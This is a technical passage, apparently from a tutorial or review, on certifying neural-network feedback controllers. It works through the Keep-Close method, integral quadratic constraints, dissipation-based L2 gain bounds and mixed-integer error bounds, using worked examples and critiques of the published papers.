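This version has no varying gain, but the training error now depends on the unknown real state x. The training error can therefore feed back on itself, so the analyst can no longer treat it as an outside signal. Either split is valid as long as the analyst uses the same one throughout.

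*Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach*, the first version of the method, posted in 2022 and revised in 2023, counts the conventional controller's feedback twice in the robot arm's deviation equation. The equation's coefficients, −6 and −9, belong to the closed reference loop and already include this feedback, but the equation also adds the full control difference, including Λ. In the journal version, Zenati and Aouf correctly use the plant's own coefficients, −2 and −10.

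The journal version also changes the network's inputs. In the preprint, the network receives the output y instead of the state. If D is nonzero, the control input immediately affects y, which in turn affects the control input, so the control difference appears on both sides of its own equation. Solving for it requires the matrix I − ΛD to be invertible for every admissible Λ. The journal version avoids this condition by giving the network the state and the command directly.

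### The running example with a reference loop

Take as the conventional controller u* = −4x̂ + 3r, which is the running example's network with tanh(x) replaced by x. The reference loop is then dx̂/dt = −3x̂ + 3r, and it settles at x̂ = r for any constant command. At the reference state the two controllers differ by

α = −4 tanh(x̂) + 3r − (−4x̂ + 3r) = 4(x̂ − tanh x̂),

and the deviation obeys

dζ/dt = (1 + Λ)ζ + 4(x̂ − tanh x̂).

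The command has cancelled from both terms and acts only through its effect on x and x̂.

With r held at 0.5, the reference model settles at 0.5 and the real loop at 0.574, a deviation of 0.074. The training error is 0.152 and the gain between the two states is Λ = −3.04, so the equation predicts the same steady deviation, 0.152/2.04 = 0.074.

When r is held at 1, the reference settles at 1, where the training error is 0.95. The real loop has no stable equilibrium for any constant command above 0.716, because the saturated tanh can no longer balance both the unstable plant and the command. Its only equilibrium at r = 1 is unstable and lies near x = −7, so if the loop starts at rest, x grows without limit. The deviation equation remains exact throughout, but 1 + Λ turns positive as x grows, so a bound on ζ requires limits on Λ that hold wherever the trajectory goes.

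### What the subtraction assumes

Subtracting Ax̂ from Ax gives Aζ only if both loops have the same A. If the reference uses a different matrix Â, the extra term (A − Â)x̂ appears. This term is manageable because x̂ is known and the term acts like one more training error.

**Equal initial states.** Zenati and Aouf start the reference model from the plant's initial state, so that ζ(0) = 0. They cite as an advantage that the method works from any initial state, unlike analyses that require the plant to start at zero. The method has this advantage only if the initial state is known exactly, but a lander's navigation system only estimates position and velocity.

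If the estimate is off, the store V(0) at the start is no longer zero, and the bound becomes

‖z‖₂² ≤ γ²(‖d‖₂² + ‖x̂‖₂² + V(0)).

Wang and colleagues include a term of this type in their definition of the gain. It is a function of the two initial states and is zero when they are equal. Its effect is often modest. In the running example, the deviation shrinks at a rate of at least 0.68 while both states stay within 1 of zero, so an initial mismatch of 0.1 adds at most 0.086 to the deviation's L2 norm. The term is still necessary, because without V(0) the bound would imply zero deviation when there is no command and the reference is at rest, even if the initial states differ.

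Zenati and Aouf assume zero training error at the origin, α(0, 0) = 0, reasoning that neither controller acts when the state and command are zero. But a network with biases generally does act there. If we add a constant 0.1 to the running example's network and leave the command at zero, the reference model stays at rest while the real loop drifts to 0.033 and remains there. The deviation is then positive while the reference signals are zero, so no finite γ is valid.

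Their robot-arm network has 13 hidden biases and one output bias. They don't report the values, so readers cannot check whether the condition holds. A designer could subtract the constant π(0, 0) from the network's output, but this changes the controller, which the method is meant to leave unchanged. The alternative, treating the constant as a separate input, makes the bound grow with time.

A small tracking error is useful only if the reference itself performs well. For the arm, the designers chose the linear reference first and trained the network to imitate it. For the lander, they trained the network to imitate a classical Apollo guidance law, which is nonlinear, so they needed a linear reference afterwards. They fitted its drag coefficients by regression and then placed the poles (which set how fast the loop responds) so that transients die out in the desired time. The certificate bounds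 the distance from the network-controlled lander to this fitted model. For the distance from the fitted model to the Apollo law, Zenati and Aouf give only a plot of one simulated scenario. A guarantee relative to the Apollo law would need a bound on that distance too, added to the first.

### Two ways to measure the error

The two versions of Keep-Close also divide the deviation by different things. The preprint uses the two outputs:

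‖y − ŷ‖₂ ≤ γ (‖y‖₂² + ‖ŷ‖₂²)^½.

The right-hand side contains y, the very output that the user wants to predict. The preprint removes it with two elementary inequalities. The root is at most ‖y‖₂ + ‖ŷ‖₂, and ‖y‖₂ is at most ‖y − ŷ‖₂ + ‖ŷ‖₂. Together they give ‖y − ŷ‖₂ ≤ γ(‖y − ŷ‖₂ + 2‖ŷ‖₂), and moving the deviation to the left yields

‖y − ŷ‖₂ ≤ [2γ/(1 − γ)] ‖ŷ‖₂.

The last step divides by 1 − γ, so it works only for γ below 1. For the arm, the preprint's γ of 0.05669 becomes 0.1202, about twice as large. Keeping the square root instead of replacing it with a sum avoids part of this increase. The factor is then (γ² + γ√(2 − γ²))/(1 − γ²), which is 0.0836 for the same γ.

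The condition γ < 1 matters because this ratio stays small even when the controller fails badly. The ratio is exactly 1 if the controller leaves the output at zero, and it approaches 1 if the output grows without bound. It cannot exceed √2 for any pair of signals, so a certified γ of 1.5 would provide no information about the controller.

The journal version divides by (‖d‖₂² + ‖x̂‖₂²)^½ instead. The analyst can compute both norms by simulating the reference loop, before the network has controlled anything, and the bound needs no conversion. The running example shows the difference when the command is held for a long time:

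| Command | Real loop | Reference loop | Preprint's ratio | Journal version's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | settles at 0.574 | settles at 0.5 | 0.098 | 0.105 |
| 1 | diverges | settles at 1 | tends to 1 | grows without limit |

The two measures nearly agree for a loop that works, but only the journal version's ratio shows how badly the diverging loop fails.

The newer measure has its own weakness because it adds quantities with different units. The lander's x̂ contains positions in metres and velocities in metres per second, and the position values are far larger. Zenati and Aouf report γ = 0.0119 for one velocity component and describe it as an error below 1.19 per cent of the reference output. However, the denominator is the norm of the whole reference state, which has a magnitude of about 8,400 at the start of the descent, nearly all of it from position. Multiplying 8,400 by 0.0119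 gives 100 metres per second, about half the velocity component's initial value of 206. Scaling each state by its typical size before the analysis would make such percentages easier to interpret.

The arm's result, γ = 0.04009, has a related problem. Its printed denominator includes only the command and the angle, but the theorem's denominator also includes the arm's angular velocity. Leaving out the velocity makes the denominator smaller, so the printed claim is stronger than the one the theorem supports.

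The journal version's figure of 0.04009 equals the preprint's 0.05669 divided by √2, to every digit printed. This is puzzling because Zenati and Aouf changed the arm's deviation equations, the denominator and the software between the two versions, so the figures should have no simple relation. None of the changes obviously produces a factor of √2, and the journal version does not mention it. The match may be a coincidence, but an engineer should not rely on the figure until an independent calculation has reproduced it.

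## Bounding the plant uncertainty and the training error

Two inputs to the deviation system are hard to analyze directly. The plant uncertainty δ is unknown, and the training error α is a complicated nonlinear function. In both cases, the analysis replaces the block that produces the signal with an inequality that the block's input and output always satisfy. As with embedding, a bound proved for every signal that satisfies the inequality also holds for the real one, but it is somewhat conservative.

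### Sectors

Suppose Δ is a fixed curve, so that δ(t) depends only on y(t), and its graph lies between the lines δ = ay and δ = by, with a < b. Engineers call the region between the lines a sector. Inside it, δ − ay and by − δ never have opposite signs, so

(δ − ay)(by − δ) = −ab y² + (a + b)yδ − δ² ≥ 0.

The middle expression is a quadratic form in (y, δ) whose matrix has rows (−ab, (a + b)/2) and ((a + b)/2, −1). The earlier inequality for tanh neurons, Δφ(Δv − Δφ) ≥ 0, is the case a = 0, b = 1.

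To use a sector in a proof, the analyst adds a multiple of the inequality to dV/dt. Take dx/dt = −2x + δ, where the analyst knows only that |δ| ≤ |x| (a = −1, b = 1). With V = x²,

dV/dt + 2(x² − δ²) = −(x − δ)² − x² − δ².

The right side is negative unless x and δ are both zero. The added term is never negative, so dV/dt is negative whenever x is not zero, and x returns to zero for every such δ. The factor 2 is a weight like those for the neurons, and is usually written λ.

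### The gravity term in the robot arm

Gravity exerts a torque on the robot arm proportional to sin θ, where θ is the angle from hanging straight down. Zenati and Aouf replace sin θ with θ in the nominal plant and treat the difference, δ = θ − sin θ, as uncertainty. The ratio δ/θ = 1 − (sin θ)/θ tends to 0 at θ = 0 and rises to 1 − 2/π = 0.3634 at θ = π/2. The sector for |θ| ≤ π/2 therefore runs from 0 to 0.3634, and they round the upper limit up to 0.364, which keeps the bound valid. The bound fails outside this range, where the ratio is 1 with the arm upright and reaches a maximum of 1.22.

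Zenati and Aouf also call the curve slope-restricted and describe 0.364 as the result of a slope calculation. This number is the slope of a line from the origin to the curve. The slope of the curve itself is 1 − cos θ, which passes 0.364 at about 50 degrees and reaches 1 at 90 degrees.

This matters if the analyst uses Zames–Falb inequalities, which exploit limits on a curve's slope. Suppose the slope stays between 0 and k, and let v = θ − δ/k. Then v and δ rise and fall together, so shifting v in time can only weaken the match between them:

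∫ δ(t) [v(t) − v(t − h)] dt ≥ 0

for any shift h, with the integral taken over all time. With k = 0.364 the inequality is false for this curve. Let θ alternate every second between 1.57 and 0.88, and let h be one second. Then δ alternates between 0.570 and 0.109, but v alternates between 0.004 and 0.580, so v is large exactly when δ is small. Each two-second cycle adds −0.27 to the integral. With the correct k = 1, each cycle adds 0.11.

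An analyst can safely combine the two descriptions, with 0.364 in the sector inequality and 1 in the Zames–Falb inequality. Zenati and Aouf don't say which type their software used for the arm, so readers can't tell whether the confusion affects the result.

### Inequalities with memory

The Zames–Falb inequality involves a past value, v(t − h), which a quadratic form in the present values y(t) and δ(t) cannot contain. An integral quadratic constraint, or IQC, makes room for the past by passing y and δ through a linear filter Ψ with its own state ψ:

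dψ/dt = A_Ψ ψ + B₁δ + B₂y,  r = C_Ψ ψ + D₁δ + D₂y,  ψ(0) = 0.

The constraint is then

∫₀ᵀ rᵀMr dt ≥ 0,

where M is a constant symmetric matrix. The filter exists only in the analysis, and nobody builds it into the controller. A sector needs no filter, because r is simply (y, δ). In the frequency domain, Ψ and M combine into a single frequency-dependent matrix, Π = Ψ*MΨ, called the multiplier.

| Deleted block | What the analyst knows | Filter |
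|---|---|---|
| Static curve in a sector | δ lies between ay and by | None |
| Static curve with limited slope | Slope lies between 0 and k | Supplies weighted past values |
| Delay of at most τ | Slow signals hardly change | High-pass filter on y |
| Unmodelled linear dynamics | Largest response at each frequency | Follows that limit |

A filter tightens the bound on the effect of a delay. If the output arrives τ seconds late, then δ(t) = y(t − τ) − y(t). For a sine wave of frequency ω, the amplitude of δ is 2|sin(ωτ/2)| times that of y. With a delay of 20 milliseconds, this factor is 0.02 at 1 radian per second and reaches 2 at 157 radians per second. Without a filter, the bound on δ must allow a factor of 2 at every frequency, so it is the same for a delay of 20 milliseconds as for one of 20 seconds. With a high-pass filter whose gain stays above the true factor, the bound reflects that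 the delay barely changes slow signals.

### Constraints that hold at every time, or only in the end

An IQC is hard if it holds for every finite T. It is soft if it holds only over infinite time. The difference matters because the dissipation argument integrates up to a finite T and arrives at

V(T) + λ ∫₀ᵀ rᵀMr dt + (1/γ²) ∫₀ᵀ |z|² dt ≤ ∫₀ᵀ |η|² dt,

where η = (d, x̂). To get a bound on z, the analyst drops the first two terms, which is legitimate only if their sum is not negative. V(T) is never negative, and a hard IQC guarantees the same for the integral next to it. A soft IQC does not. Letting T go to infinity first doesn't help, because the proof has not yet shown that the signals have finite norms. Seiler, Packard and Balas pointed out this mismatch in 2010.

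Whether an IQC is hard can depend on how the analyst writes it. Suppose the output norm of a block never exceeds its input norm, and the block cannot respond to future inputs. Then ∫₀ᵀ (y² − δ²) dt ≥ 0 for every T. Now send y through the filter

dψ/dt = −ψ + y,  r₁ = 2ψ − y,

which has gain 1 at every frequency but holds back some of the signal's energy. Over infinite time r₁ has the same norm as y, so ∫ (r₁² − δ²) dt ≥ 0 is also true. But let y and δ both equal 1 for one second and then 0. At T = 1 the integral is −0.80, and it climbs back to zero only afterwards. Both inequalities come from the same multiplier Π. As *Conditions for the equivalence between IQC and graph separation stability results* (2017) puts it in general terms, every factorisation of Π into Ψ and M is soft, but only certain ones are hard.

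A hard factorisation exists if the block of Π acting on y is positive definite at every frequency and the block acting on δ is negative definite, according to *An Overview of Integral Quadratic Constraints for Delayed Nonlinear and Parameter-Varying Systems* (2015). The resulting filter has a stable inverse, which the filter in the example lacks. In the same year, Peter Seiler showed that, for multipliers of this class, a dissipation proof with the right factorisation is no more conservative than the original frequency-domain test. For constant multipliers with these signs, *Scaled Graph Containment for Feedback Stability* (2026) proves that soft and hard constraints are equivalent. The arm's sector, with a = 0, narrowly fails the sign condition, but its constraint is still hard because the inequality holds at every instant and therefore over every interval.

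Other work removes the need for hard constraints. In the example, the integral up to T never falls below −2ψ(T)², where 2ψ(T)² is the energy still held in the filter. If V is at least λ times that energy, the sum of the two dropped terms is still non-negative and the proof holds. *Reachability Analysis Using Dissipation Inequalities For Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2018) uses a lower bound of this type to bring soft IQCs into finite-time proofs. For LPV systems, Pfifer and Seiler (2016) showed in *Less Conservative Robustness Analysis of Linear Parameter Varying Systems* that, under a similar sign condition, the analyst needs neither hard IQCs nor a non-negative V. Only the sum of V and the energy hidden in the constraints must be non-negative, which leaves the solver more choices of P and can lower the certified gain. In Keep-Close, Zenati and Aouf instead assume that a hard factorisation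 is available and require P to be positive semidefinite.

### Splitting the training error

The training error needs no unknown operator, since the analyst has both controllers and can evaluate α(d, x̂) anywhere. It still has to enter the matrix inequality in linear or quadratic form. Zenati and Aouf split it into a linear part and a remainder,

α(d, x̂) = L₁d + L₂x̂ + ε,

where L₁ and L₂ are the derivatives of α at the origin, and they assume that |ε| ≤ κ₁|d| + κ₂|x̂|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this gives |ε| ≤ κ|η| with κ² = κ₁² + κ₂². The condition κ²|η|² − |ε|² ≥ 0 is then an IQC without a filter.

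In the running example, α = 4(x̂ − tanh x̂). Its slope at the origin is zero, so the error consists entirely of the remainder. The smallest valid κ on |x̂| ≤ R is 4(1 − tanh(R)/R), which is 0.30 for R = 0.5, 0.95 for R = 1 and 2.07 for R = 2. As R grows, κ approaches 4, the entire feedback gain of the reference controller. Each constant therefore depends on the region. Zenati and Aouf assert that constants between 0 and 1 always exist. This is false here for R = 2, but their proof only needs the constants to be finite, and they are finite on a bounded region if α is smooth and vanishes at the origin. The region restricts only d and x̂, so the analyst can check that they stay in it by studying the reference loop alone.

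It is harder to find κ than to show that it exists. For the arm, Zenati and Aouf state limits of ±0.2 without a calculation. For the lander, they take the limits from a graph of ε against velocity, although the network also receives position. Such a graph shows finitely many points on one slice of a six-dimensional space. It is also least informative near the origin, where a tiny error can be large relative to η.

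If the small, steep step from the earlier sampling example is at the origin, training leaves an error of 0.01 tanh(1000x̂). The slope of this error at the origin is 10, so the linear part is 10x̂ and the remainder is close to −10x̂ almost everywhere else. The split therefore gives a κ of nearly 10, even though the error never exceeds 0.01.

The proof works for any fixed L₁ and L₂, not just the derivatives at the origin, as long as κ bounds the remainder. With L₂ = 5, the κ for this small step falls to about 5. It cannot fall much further, because the error is 10x̂ near the origin and almost nothing farther out. Choosing L₁ and L₂ freely also removes one obstacle to treating ReLU networks, which may have no derivative at the origin.

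### Computing the largest error exactly

Researchers can rigorously bound the error of a network trained to imitate a model predictive controller. Such a controller plans several inputs ahead by solving an optimisation problem, applies the first input, and plans again from the new state. If the plant and constraints are linear and the cost is quadratic, the control law is piecewise affine (made of flat pieces), as is the output of a ReLU network. The control law can have an enormous number of pieces, so a small network often takes much less computation to run.

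Fabiani and Goulart (2021), in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, compute the largest difference between the two controllers over all permitted states. Their mixed-integer program has the usual binary variable for each ReLU and another for each constraint of the planning problem, which indicates whether the constraint is active at the optimum. Once these variables are fixed, both controllers obey linear equations. The solver searches over the state and the binary variables together and returns the exact maximum and the state where it occurs. The designer can add that state to the training data.

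Fabiani and Goulart tested the method on six arrangements of coupled oscillating masses, with four to eight states and up to three inputs, each limited to ±1. The networks had 41 to 73 neurons. Finding the largest error took between 13 seconds and 35 minutes on a laptop, and the errors ranged from 0.002 to 0.283. In the case with the 0.283 error, the average cost over simulations from 1,000 starting states was only about one part in 100,000 above that of the predictive controller. Comparing average costs would therefore not have revealed an error larger than a quarter of the input limit.

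Keep-Close requires a bound that shrinks to zero with the reference signals, so a maximum error does not directly give κ. Fabiani and Goulart use another mixed-integer program to compute the error's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in the error to the change in state that causes it. If the error is zero at the origin, this constant is a valid κ for the whole of α, though often larger than necessary. In the running example, it is 2.32 on |x̂| ≤ 1, where 0.95 would be enough.

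Fabiani and Goulart's stability proof uses the maximum error to show that the state comes close to the origin, and the Lipschitz constant to show that it converges there. All six networks met the condition on the maximum error, but two failed the condition on the Lipschitz constant. Fabiani and Goulart numerically estimated some of the quantities behind the thresholds, so the stability claims for these examples are less rigorous than the error values.

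Such programs quickly become hard to solve. Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, tried to solve them faster by first computing tighter limits on the input to each neuron. They trained 100 deep networks with six layers of ten neurons and 100 wide networks with a single layer of 60, for a plant with four states and two inputs. With an hour per problem on a server, they found the exact worst-case error for 63 to 73 of the deep networks, depending on how they computed the limits, but for only 19 to 25 of the wide ones. For the deep networks, the tightest method reduced the average width of the output limits from 130 to 23 but solved only six more problems than plain interval arithmetic.

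Sosnin and Tsay suggest that much of the remaining difficulty comes from encoding the predictive controller, which tighter limits on the network don't simplify. Their other experiment, which didn't involve the predictive controller, supports this. They bounded where each network could drive the plant in four time steps, and tighter limits let them solve this problem for all 100 deep networks, up from 76.

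This is encouraging for Keep-Close, whose linear reference controllers need no binary variables. A ReLU network as small as the arm's, with 13 hidden neurons, should be easy to handle with a mixed-integer program. But the published arm and lander networks have smooth activations, so the program would need piecewise-linear bounds on those activations and would give an upper bound instead of the exact maximum. The lander's network, with 120 hidden neurons, is also larger than any in these two studies.

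### The extended system

The analyst can now collect everything in one linear model. Let ψ₁ be the state of the filter for δ, and ψ₂ the state of the filter for ε. The extended system is

dζ/dt = (A + BΛ)ζ + B(L₁d + L₂x̂) + B̃δ + Bε,

dψ₁/dt = A₁ψ₁ + E₁δ + F₁(z + ŷ),

dψ₂/dt = A₂ψ₂ + E₂ε + F₂η,

z = (C + DΛ)ζ + D(L₁d + L₂x̂) + D̃δ + Dε.

The filter for δ takes z + ŷ as its input because the plant uncertainty depends on the real output y, not on the deviation z. Since the reference output ŷ is a linear combination of d and x̂, the only external inputs are the reference signals η. The output is z, δ and ε can be any signals that satisfy their IQCs, and Λ is the only varying coefficient.

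The matrices that Zenati and Aouf print for this system omit the terms E₁δ and E₂ε, through which the two signals enter the filters. An implementation should include them. If the constraints need no filters, as with plain sector constraints, ψ₁ and ψ₂ disappear and the omission has no effect.

Treating x̂ as an input adds some conservatism. The reference loop produces x̂ from d, but the extended system allows any pair (d, x̂), including pairs the loop could never generate.

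For the running example, which has no plant uncertainty, the extended system is a single equation with z = ζ:

dζ/dt = (1 + Λ)ζ + ε,  −4 ≤ Λ ≤ −1.67,  |ε| ≤ 0.954|x̂|.

The limits, rounded outward, hold while x and x̂ both stay within 1 of zero.

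## From a dissipation inequality to a certified L2 gain

The extended system has two kinds of input. The analyst can compute the reference signals η = (d, x̂) in advance, but knows the outputs q = (δ, ε) of the uncertain blocks only through the inequalities they satisfy. A useful bound on the deviation z must therefore depend on η alone and hold for every q that the inequalities allow.

To prove one, the analyst looks for a storage function V = χᵀPχ of the extended state χ = (ζ, ψ₁, ψ₂) such that, at every moment,

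dV/dt ≤ |η|² − |z|²/γ² − λ rᵀMr,

where r is the output of the filters, M is the matrix of the constraints and λ is a positive weight. Without the last term, this is the usual dissipation inequality for a gain of γ. The last term relaxes it, because V may grow faster while rᵀMr is negative. The total allowance is limited, since a hard IQC keeps the integral of rᵀMr from 0 to any later time non-negative.

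### The matrix inequality

Write the extended system with bars on its matrices:

dχ/dt = Āχ + B̄₁q + B̄₂η,

r = N₁v,  z = N₂v,  v = (χ, q, η).

N₁ and N₂ collect the coefficients of the two outputs, and v stacks everything that can vary independently in the analysis. If P depends on the parameter s, it also changes in time, and its derivative along the motion is ∂P = Σ (∂P/∂sₖ)(dsₖ/dt). The product rule gives

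dV/dt = χᵀ(ĀᵀP + PĀ + ∂P)χ + 2χᵀPB̄₁q + 2χᵀPB̄₂η.

Every term is quadratic in v. Moving all terms of the target inequality to the left therefore turns it into vᵀ[…]v ≤ 0, and the bracket is the matrix in the Keep-Close theorem. Zenati and Aouf require

Q(P) + (1/γ²) N₂ᵀN₂ + λ N₁ᵀMN₁ ≺ 0,

where ≺ 0 means negative definite and Q(P) is the symmetric matrix with the block rows

(ĀᵀP + PĀ + ∂P, PB̄₁, PB̄₂),

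(B̄₁ᵀP, 0, 0),

(B̄₂ᵀP, 0, −I).

The zero in the middle of Q(P) corresponds to q. The dynamics do not limit q, so without the λ term the inequality could never hold. The constraints supply the missing negative term, such as the −δ² in a sector inequality.

The theorem assumes that the extended system is well-posed (its equations determine all signals uniquely), that the constraints are hard, and that P is positive semidefinite. Under these assumptions, if the matrix inequality holds for every admissible value of the parameter and its rate of change, then ‖z‖₂ < γ‖η‖₂ for every nonzero η of finite norm.

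The proof takes three steps. Because the inequality is strict, it still holds if −I in the last block is replaced by −(1 − ν)I for some small ν > 0. (One ν works for all parameter values if their set is closed and bounded.) Multiplying by vᵀ on the left and v on the right gives

dV/dt ≤ (1 − ν)|η|² − |z|²/γ² − λ rᵀMr.

Integrating from 0 to T, with χ(0) = 0, and dropping V(T) and the constraint integral, which are both non-negative, leaves

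(1/γ²) ∫₀ᵀ |z|² dt ≤ (1 − ν) ∫₀ᵀ |η|² dt.

Letting T go to infinity completes the proof. The norm of z is finite because the norm of η is, so the proof does not need to assume it.

### The running example

The extended system of the running example is dζ/dt = (1 + Λ)ζ + ε, with z = ζ and |ε| ≤ κ|x̂|. Suppose 1 + Λ ≤ −a for some a > 0, so that the deviation decays at a rate of at least a. With V = pζ², the largest Λ is the hardest case, and the matrix inequality reduces to

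λκ² < 1 and 1/γ² + p²/λ < 2ap.

A larger λ makes the second condition easier, so the best λ is just below 1/κ². The right choice of p is then a/κ², and the smallest γ that the inequality can approach is κ/a. Completing a square confirms this by hand:

dV/dt ≤ (−2a²ζ² + 2aζε)/κ² = [ε² − a²ζ² − (aζ − ε)²]/κ² ≤ x̂² − (a²/κ²)ζ².

Both a and κ depend on how far the two states may move from zero:

| Both states within | a | κ | γ = κ/a |
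|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.760 | 0.081 | 0.029 |
| 0.5 | 2.146 | 0.303 | 0.141 |
| 1 | 0.680 | 0.954 | 1.40 |
| 1.2 | 0.220 | 1.221 | 5.55 |
| 1.3 | 0.030 | 1.349 | 45.4 |

Doubling the region from 0.5 to 1 makes γ ten times larger, because the training error can be about three times as large relative to x̂ and the guaranteed decay is about a third as fast. At 1.317 the guaranteed decay vanishes, and no finite γ remains. The γ of 1.40 for the larger region is valid but nearly useless as a certificate, since it allows a deviation larger than the reference signals. The γ of 0.141 for the smaller region is more informative, but it holds only for trajectories that stay within 0.5 of zero, which must be proved separately.

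The LMI adds no conservatism here. A system with Λ fixed at −1 − a and ε = κx̂ satisfies every limit the analyst supplied, and its ratio of deviation to reference state approaches κ/a for slow signals. Reducing γ would therefore require tighter information about the network or the reference signals, since changing the storage function alone would not reduce it.

### A convex search, with one weight per block

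The matrix inequality is linear in the unknowns P, λ and 1/γ² because the analyst has fixed the filters, M and the limits on Λ. Maximising 1/γ² is therefore a convex problem, and its solution gives the smallest γ that this type of certificate can prove. If the solver also chose the filters' poles, unknowns would multiply one another and the problem would no longer be convex, so analysts normally fix a set of filters beforehand.

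The theorem uses a single λ for the plant uncertainty and the training error together. This can be a serious handicap. Consider

dζ/dt = −4ζ + δ + ε,  |δ| ≤ 3|ζ|,  |ε| ≤ κ|η|.

At worst δ cancels three quarters of the decay, which leaves a decay rate of 1 and a gain of κ. The two constraints are 9ζ² − δ² ≥ 0 and κ²|η|² − ε² ≥ 0. If both have the same weight λ, the terms in ζ², δ and ε require

−8p + 2p²/λ + 9λ + 1/γ² ≤ 0.

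The sum of the first three terms has a minimum of λ, at p = 2λ. Because λ is positive, a single weight gives no finite bound. With separate weights, the solver can choose λ₁ = 1/(3κ²) for δ and λ₂ = 1/κ² for ε and obtain the exact value, γ = κ.

Separate weights cannot worsen the bound, since making them equal recovers the original condition. An analyst could also rescale one constraint by hand, but would have to guess the factor (multiplying the first by 1/3 works in this example). Similarly, several inequalities can describe one block, each with its own weight. Adding an inequality never raises the optimal γ, because the solver can set its weight to zero, but each added inequality makes the problem larger.

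### One inequality for every gain

The matrix inequality must hold for each of the infinitely many values of Λ. Polcz (2019), in *Computational analysis of nonlinear uncertain systems*, calls such conditions infinite-dimensional for this reason. A solver accepts only finitely many inequalities, so the analyst first has to reduce the condition to a finite set.

If P is constant and D is zero, as in both Keep-Close case studies, the whole matrix is affine in Λ. By convexity, the inequality then holds throughout the box of gains exactly when it holds at the corners. If D is not zero, the matrix also contains squares of Λ. The Schur complement replaces the square in |z|²/γ² with terms that are affine in Λ, in a larger matrix. But if both limits of a sector have the same sign, the constraint term can be larger inside the box than at its corners, so checking the corners no longer proves that the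 inequality holds throughout the box.

The corners must be those of the box of gains, not of the box of states and commands, because Λ is generally a nonlinear function of the theorem's parameter s = (d, c), where c is the mean-value point. Suppose the running example's plant had the controller u = −4x + 3 tanh(x), whose slope is −4 + 3 sech²(x). At x = −1 and x = 1 the slope is −2.74, so checking only these two corners gives a decay rate of 1.74. At x = 0, however, the slope is −1 and the decay rate is zero.

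The amount of computation grows with the number of entries of Λ. The lander's deviation has six states, its two uncertain blocks have three outputs each, and its reference state adds six inputs. Without filters, the matrix therefore has 18 rows, and the inequality must hold at 262,144 corners. But P has only 21 independent entries, so the analyst can solve the inequality at a few corners, check the result at all the others, add those that fail, and repeat. Checking one candidate P at every corner takes seconds. The more serious problem is that the box contains gain matrices that the network never produces. If one of its corners is unstable, no P exists, however well the real network behaves.

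**Gridding.** The analyst can instead solve the inequality at a finite grid of parameter values. This works for any dependence on the parameter and avoids artificial corners, but it does not guarantee that the inequality holds between grid points. Polcz warns that a coarse grid often returns a γ below the system's true gain. Adding points to the grid can only raise γ, which gradually approaches a valid bound.

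A theorem from Wu's 1995 doctoral thesis, which Polcz restates, makes it possible to prove the inequality over the whole region by checking it only at grid points. The inequality must hold at each grid point with a margin that covers any change in the matrix before the next point. In the running example, a grid spacing of 0.01 keeps Λ within 0.016 of its value at the nearest grid point. Because Λ enters the inequality as 2pΛζ², a margin of 0.024 at each grid point is enough when p = 0.748, the best value for the region |x| ≤ 1.

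Since a larger P magnifies every change in Λ, Wu's theorem also limits the size of P's coefficients. The required number of points per axis grows in proportion to this limit divided by the margin. If every other factor in his formula is 1, a margin of 10⁻⁵ and a limit of 1 require 100,001 points for one parameter. With two parameters, the same margin and limit require 200,001 points on each axis, or about 40 billion in total. According to Polcz, engineers usually drop the limit on P and use a margin of about 10⁻⁵ or even zero, so the result is an estimate.

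**Multipliers.** A third approach moves the varying gain out of the matrix and treats it like another uncertain block. On |x| ≤ 1, Λ stays within 1.16 of −2.84. The running example then becomes

dζ/dt = −1.84ζ + 1.16v + ε,  |v| ≤ |ζ|,

and the constraint ζ² − v² ≥ 0 gets its own weight. This leads to one slightly larger matrix inequality in place of two, and the resulting γ is again 1.40. For the lander, 18 extra signals and 18 weights would replace all 262,144 corners with a single inequality of 36 rows.

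When P is constant and the matrix is affine in the parameters, the corner test is exact, so multiplier conditions can't be less conservative, and with several parameters they are usually more so. Extra multipliers can remove some of this conservatism. A 1996 method of El Ghaoui and Scorletti, which Polcz presents in detail, uses the fact that multiplying a vector w by a scalar parameter θ gives a vector parallel to w. The product (θw)ᵀGw is then zero for any skew-symmetric matrix G, so the solver can add it to the inequality without weakening the guarantee.

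Polcz's own method also adds expressions that equal zero, but it applies to polynomial and rational functions of the parameter. A small case shows how this works. Suppose the aim is to prove x² − v² ≥ 0, where v = θx and |θ| ≤ 1. If x and v count as independent, the claim is false. But −2v(θx − v) is zero for the actual v, and adding it gives

x² − 2θxv + v²,

which is non-negative for all x and v at θ = 1 and θ = −1, and therefore for every θ in between. Two corner checks have now proved a statement that is quadratic in θ. The method needs additional unknowns for these terms, and its success depends on which relations the analyst includes. Polcz devotes much of his thesis to choosing them systematically and keeping the matrices small.

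### Letting the storage function follow the gain

With a constant P, the derivative of V doesn't contain the rate of change of Λ. The certificate therefore covers gains that vary arbitrarily fast, including gains that jump. This is convenient, but the robot arm shows that it can be too much to ask. Without uncertainty and training error, the arm's deviation in angle, e, obeys

d²e/dt² + 2 de/dt + (10 − Λ)e = 0.

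Suppose that Λ stays between 0 and 9. Every constant gain in this range gives a stable equation, but no constant P works for the whole range. For equations of this form, a common P exists only if the square roots of the largest and smallest stiffness differ by less than the damping coefficient, which is 2. Here the square roots are √10 and 1, which differ by 2.16. The largest range starting at zero that a constant P can cover ends at about 8.65.

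A storage function that depends on Λ removes this obstacle. Take

V = (12 − Λ)e² + 2e(de/dt) + (de/dt)².

Differentiating along the motion gives

dV/dt = −2(de/dt)² − [2(10 − Λ) + dΛ/dt] e².

The bracket stays positive as long as Λ falls by less than 2 per second, and Λ can rise at any rate. This allows a larger range of gains, but the analyst now has to prove a rate limit. That limit is demanding under Zenati and Aouf's printed formula for the arm's gain, 2.16s/(1 − 0.90s). Near Λ = 9, the gain changes about 49 times as fast as the activation's slope s, so s could fall by at most 0.041 per second.

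Wu and co-authors developed the general version in the 1990s. The analyst chooses functions f₁, f₂, … of the parameter and writes P = P₀ + P₁f₁ + P₂f₂ + …, and the solver finds the coefficient matrices. The rate enters the inequality linearly, so the analyst can treat it as an independent variable and check only the corners of its box. But the product of P and Ā now generally contains squares of Λ (they happen to cancel in the arm example), so checking only the corners of the gain box is no longer enough. The number of cases also multiplies. If the lander's P depended on all 18 entries of Λ, each gain matrix would need 262,144 rate checks, and combining the corners of both boxes would give about 69 billion checks.

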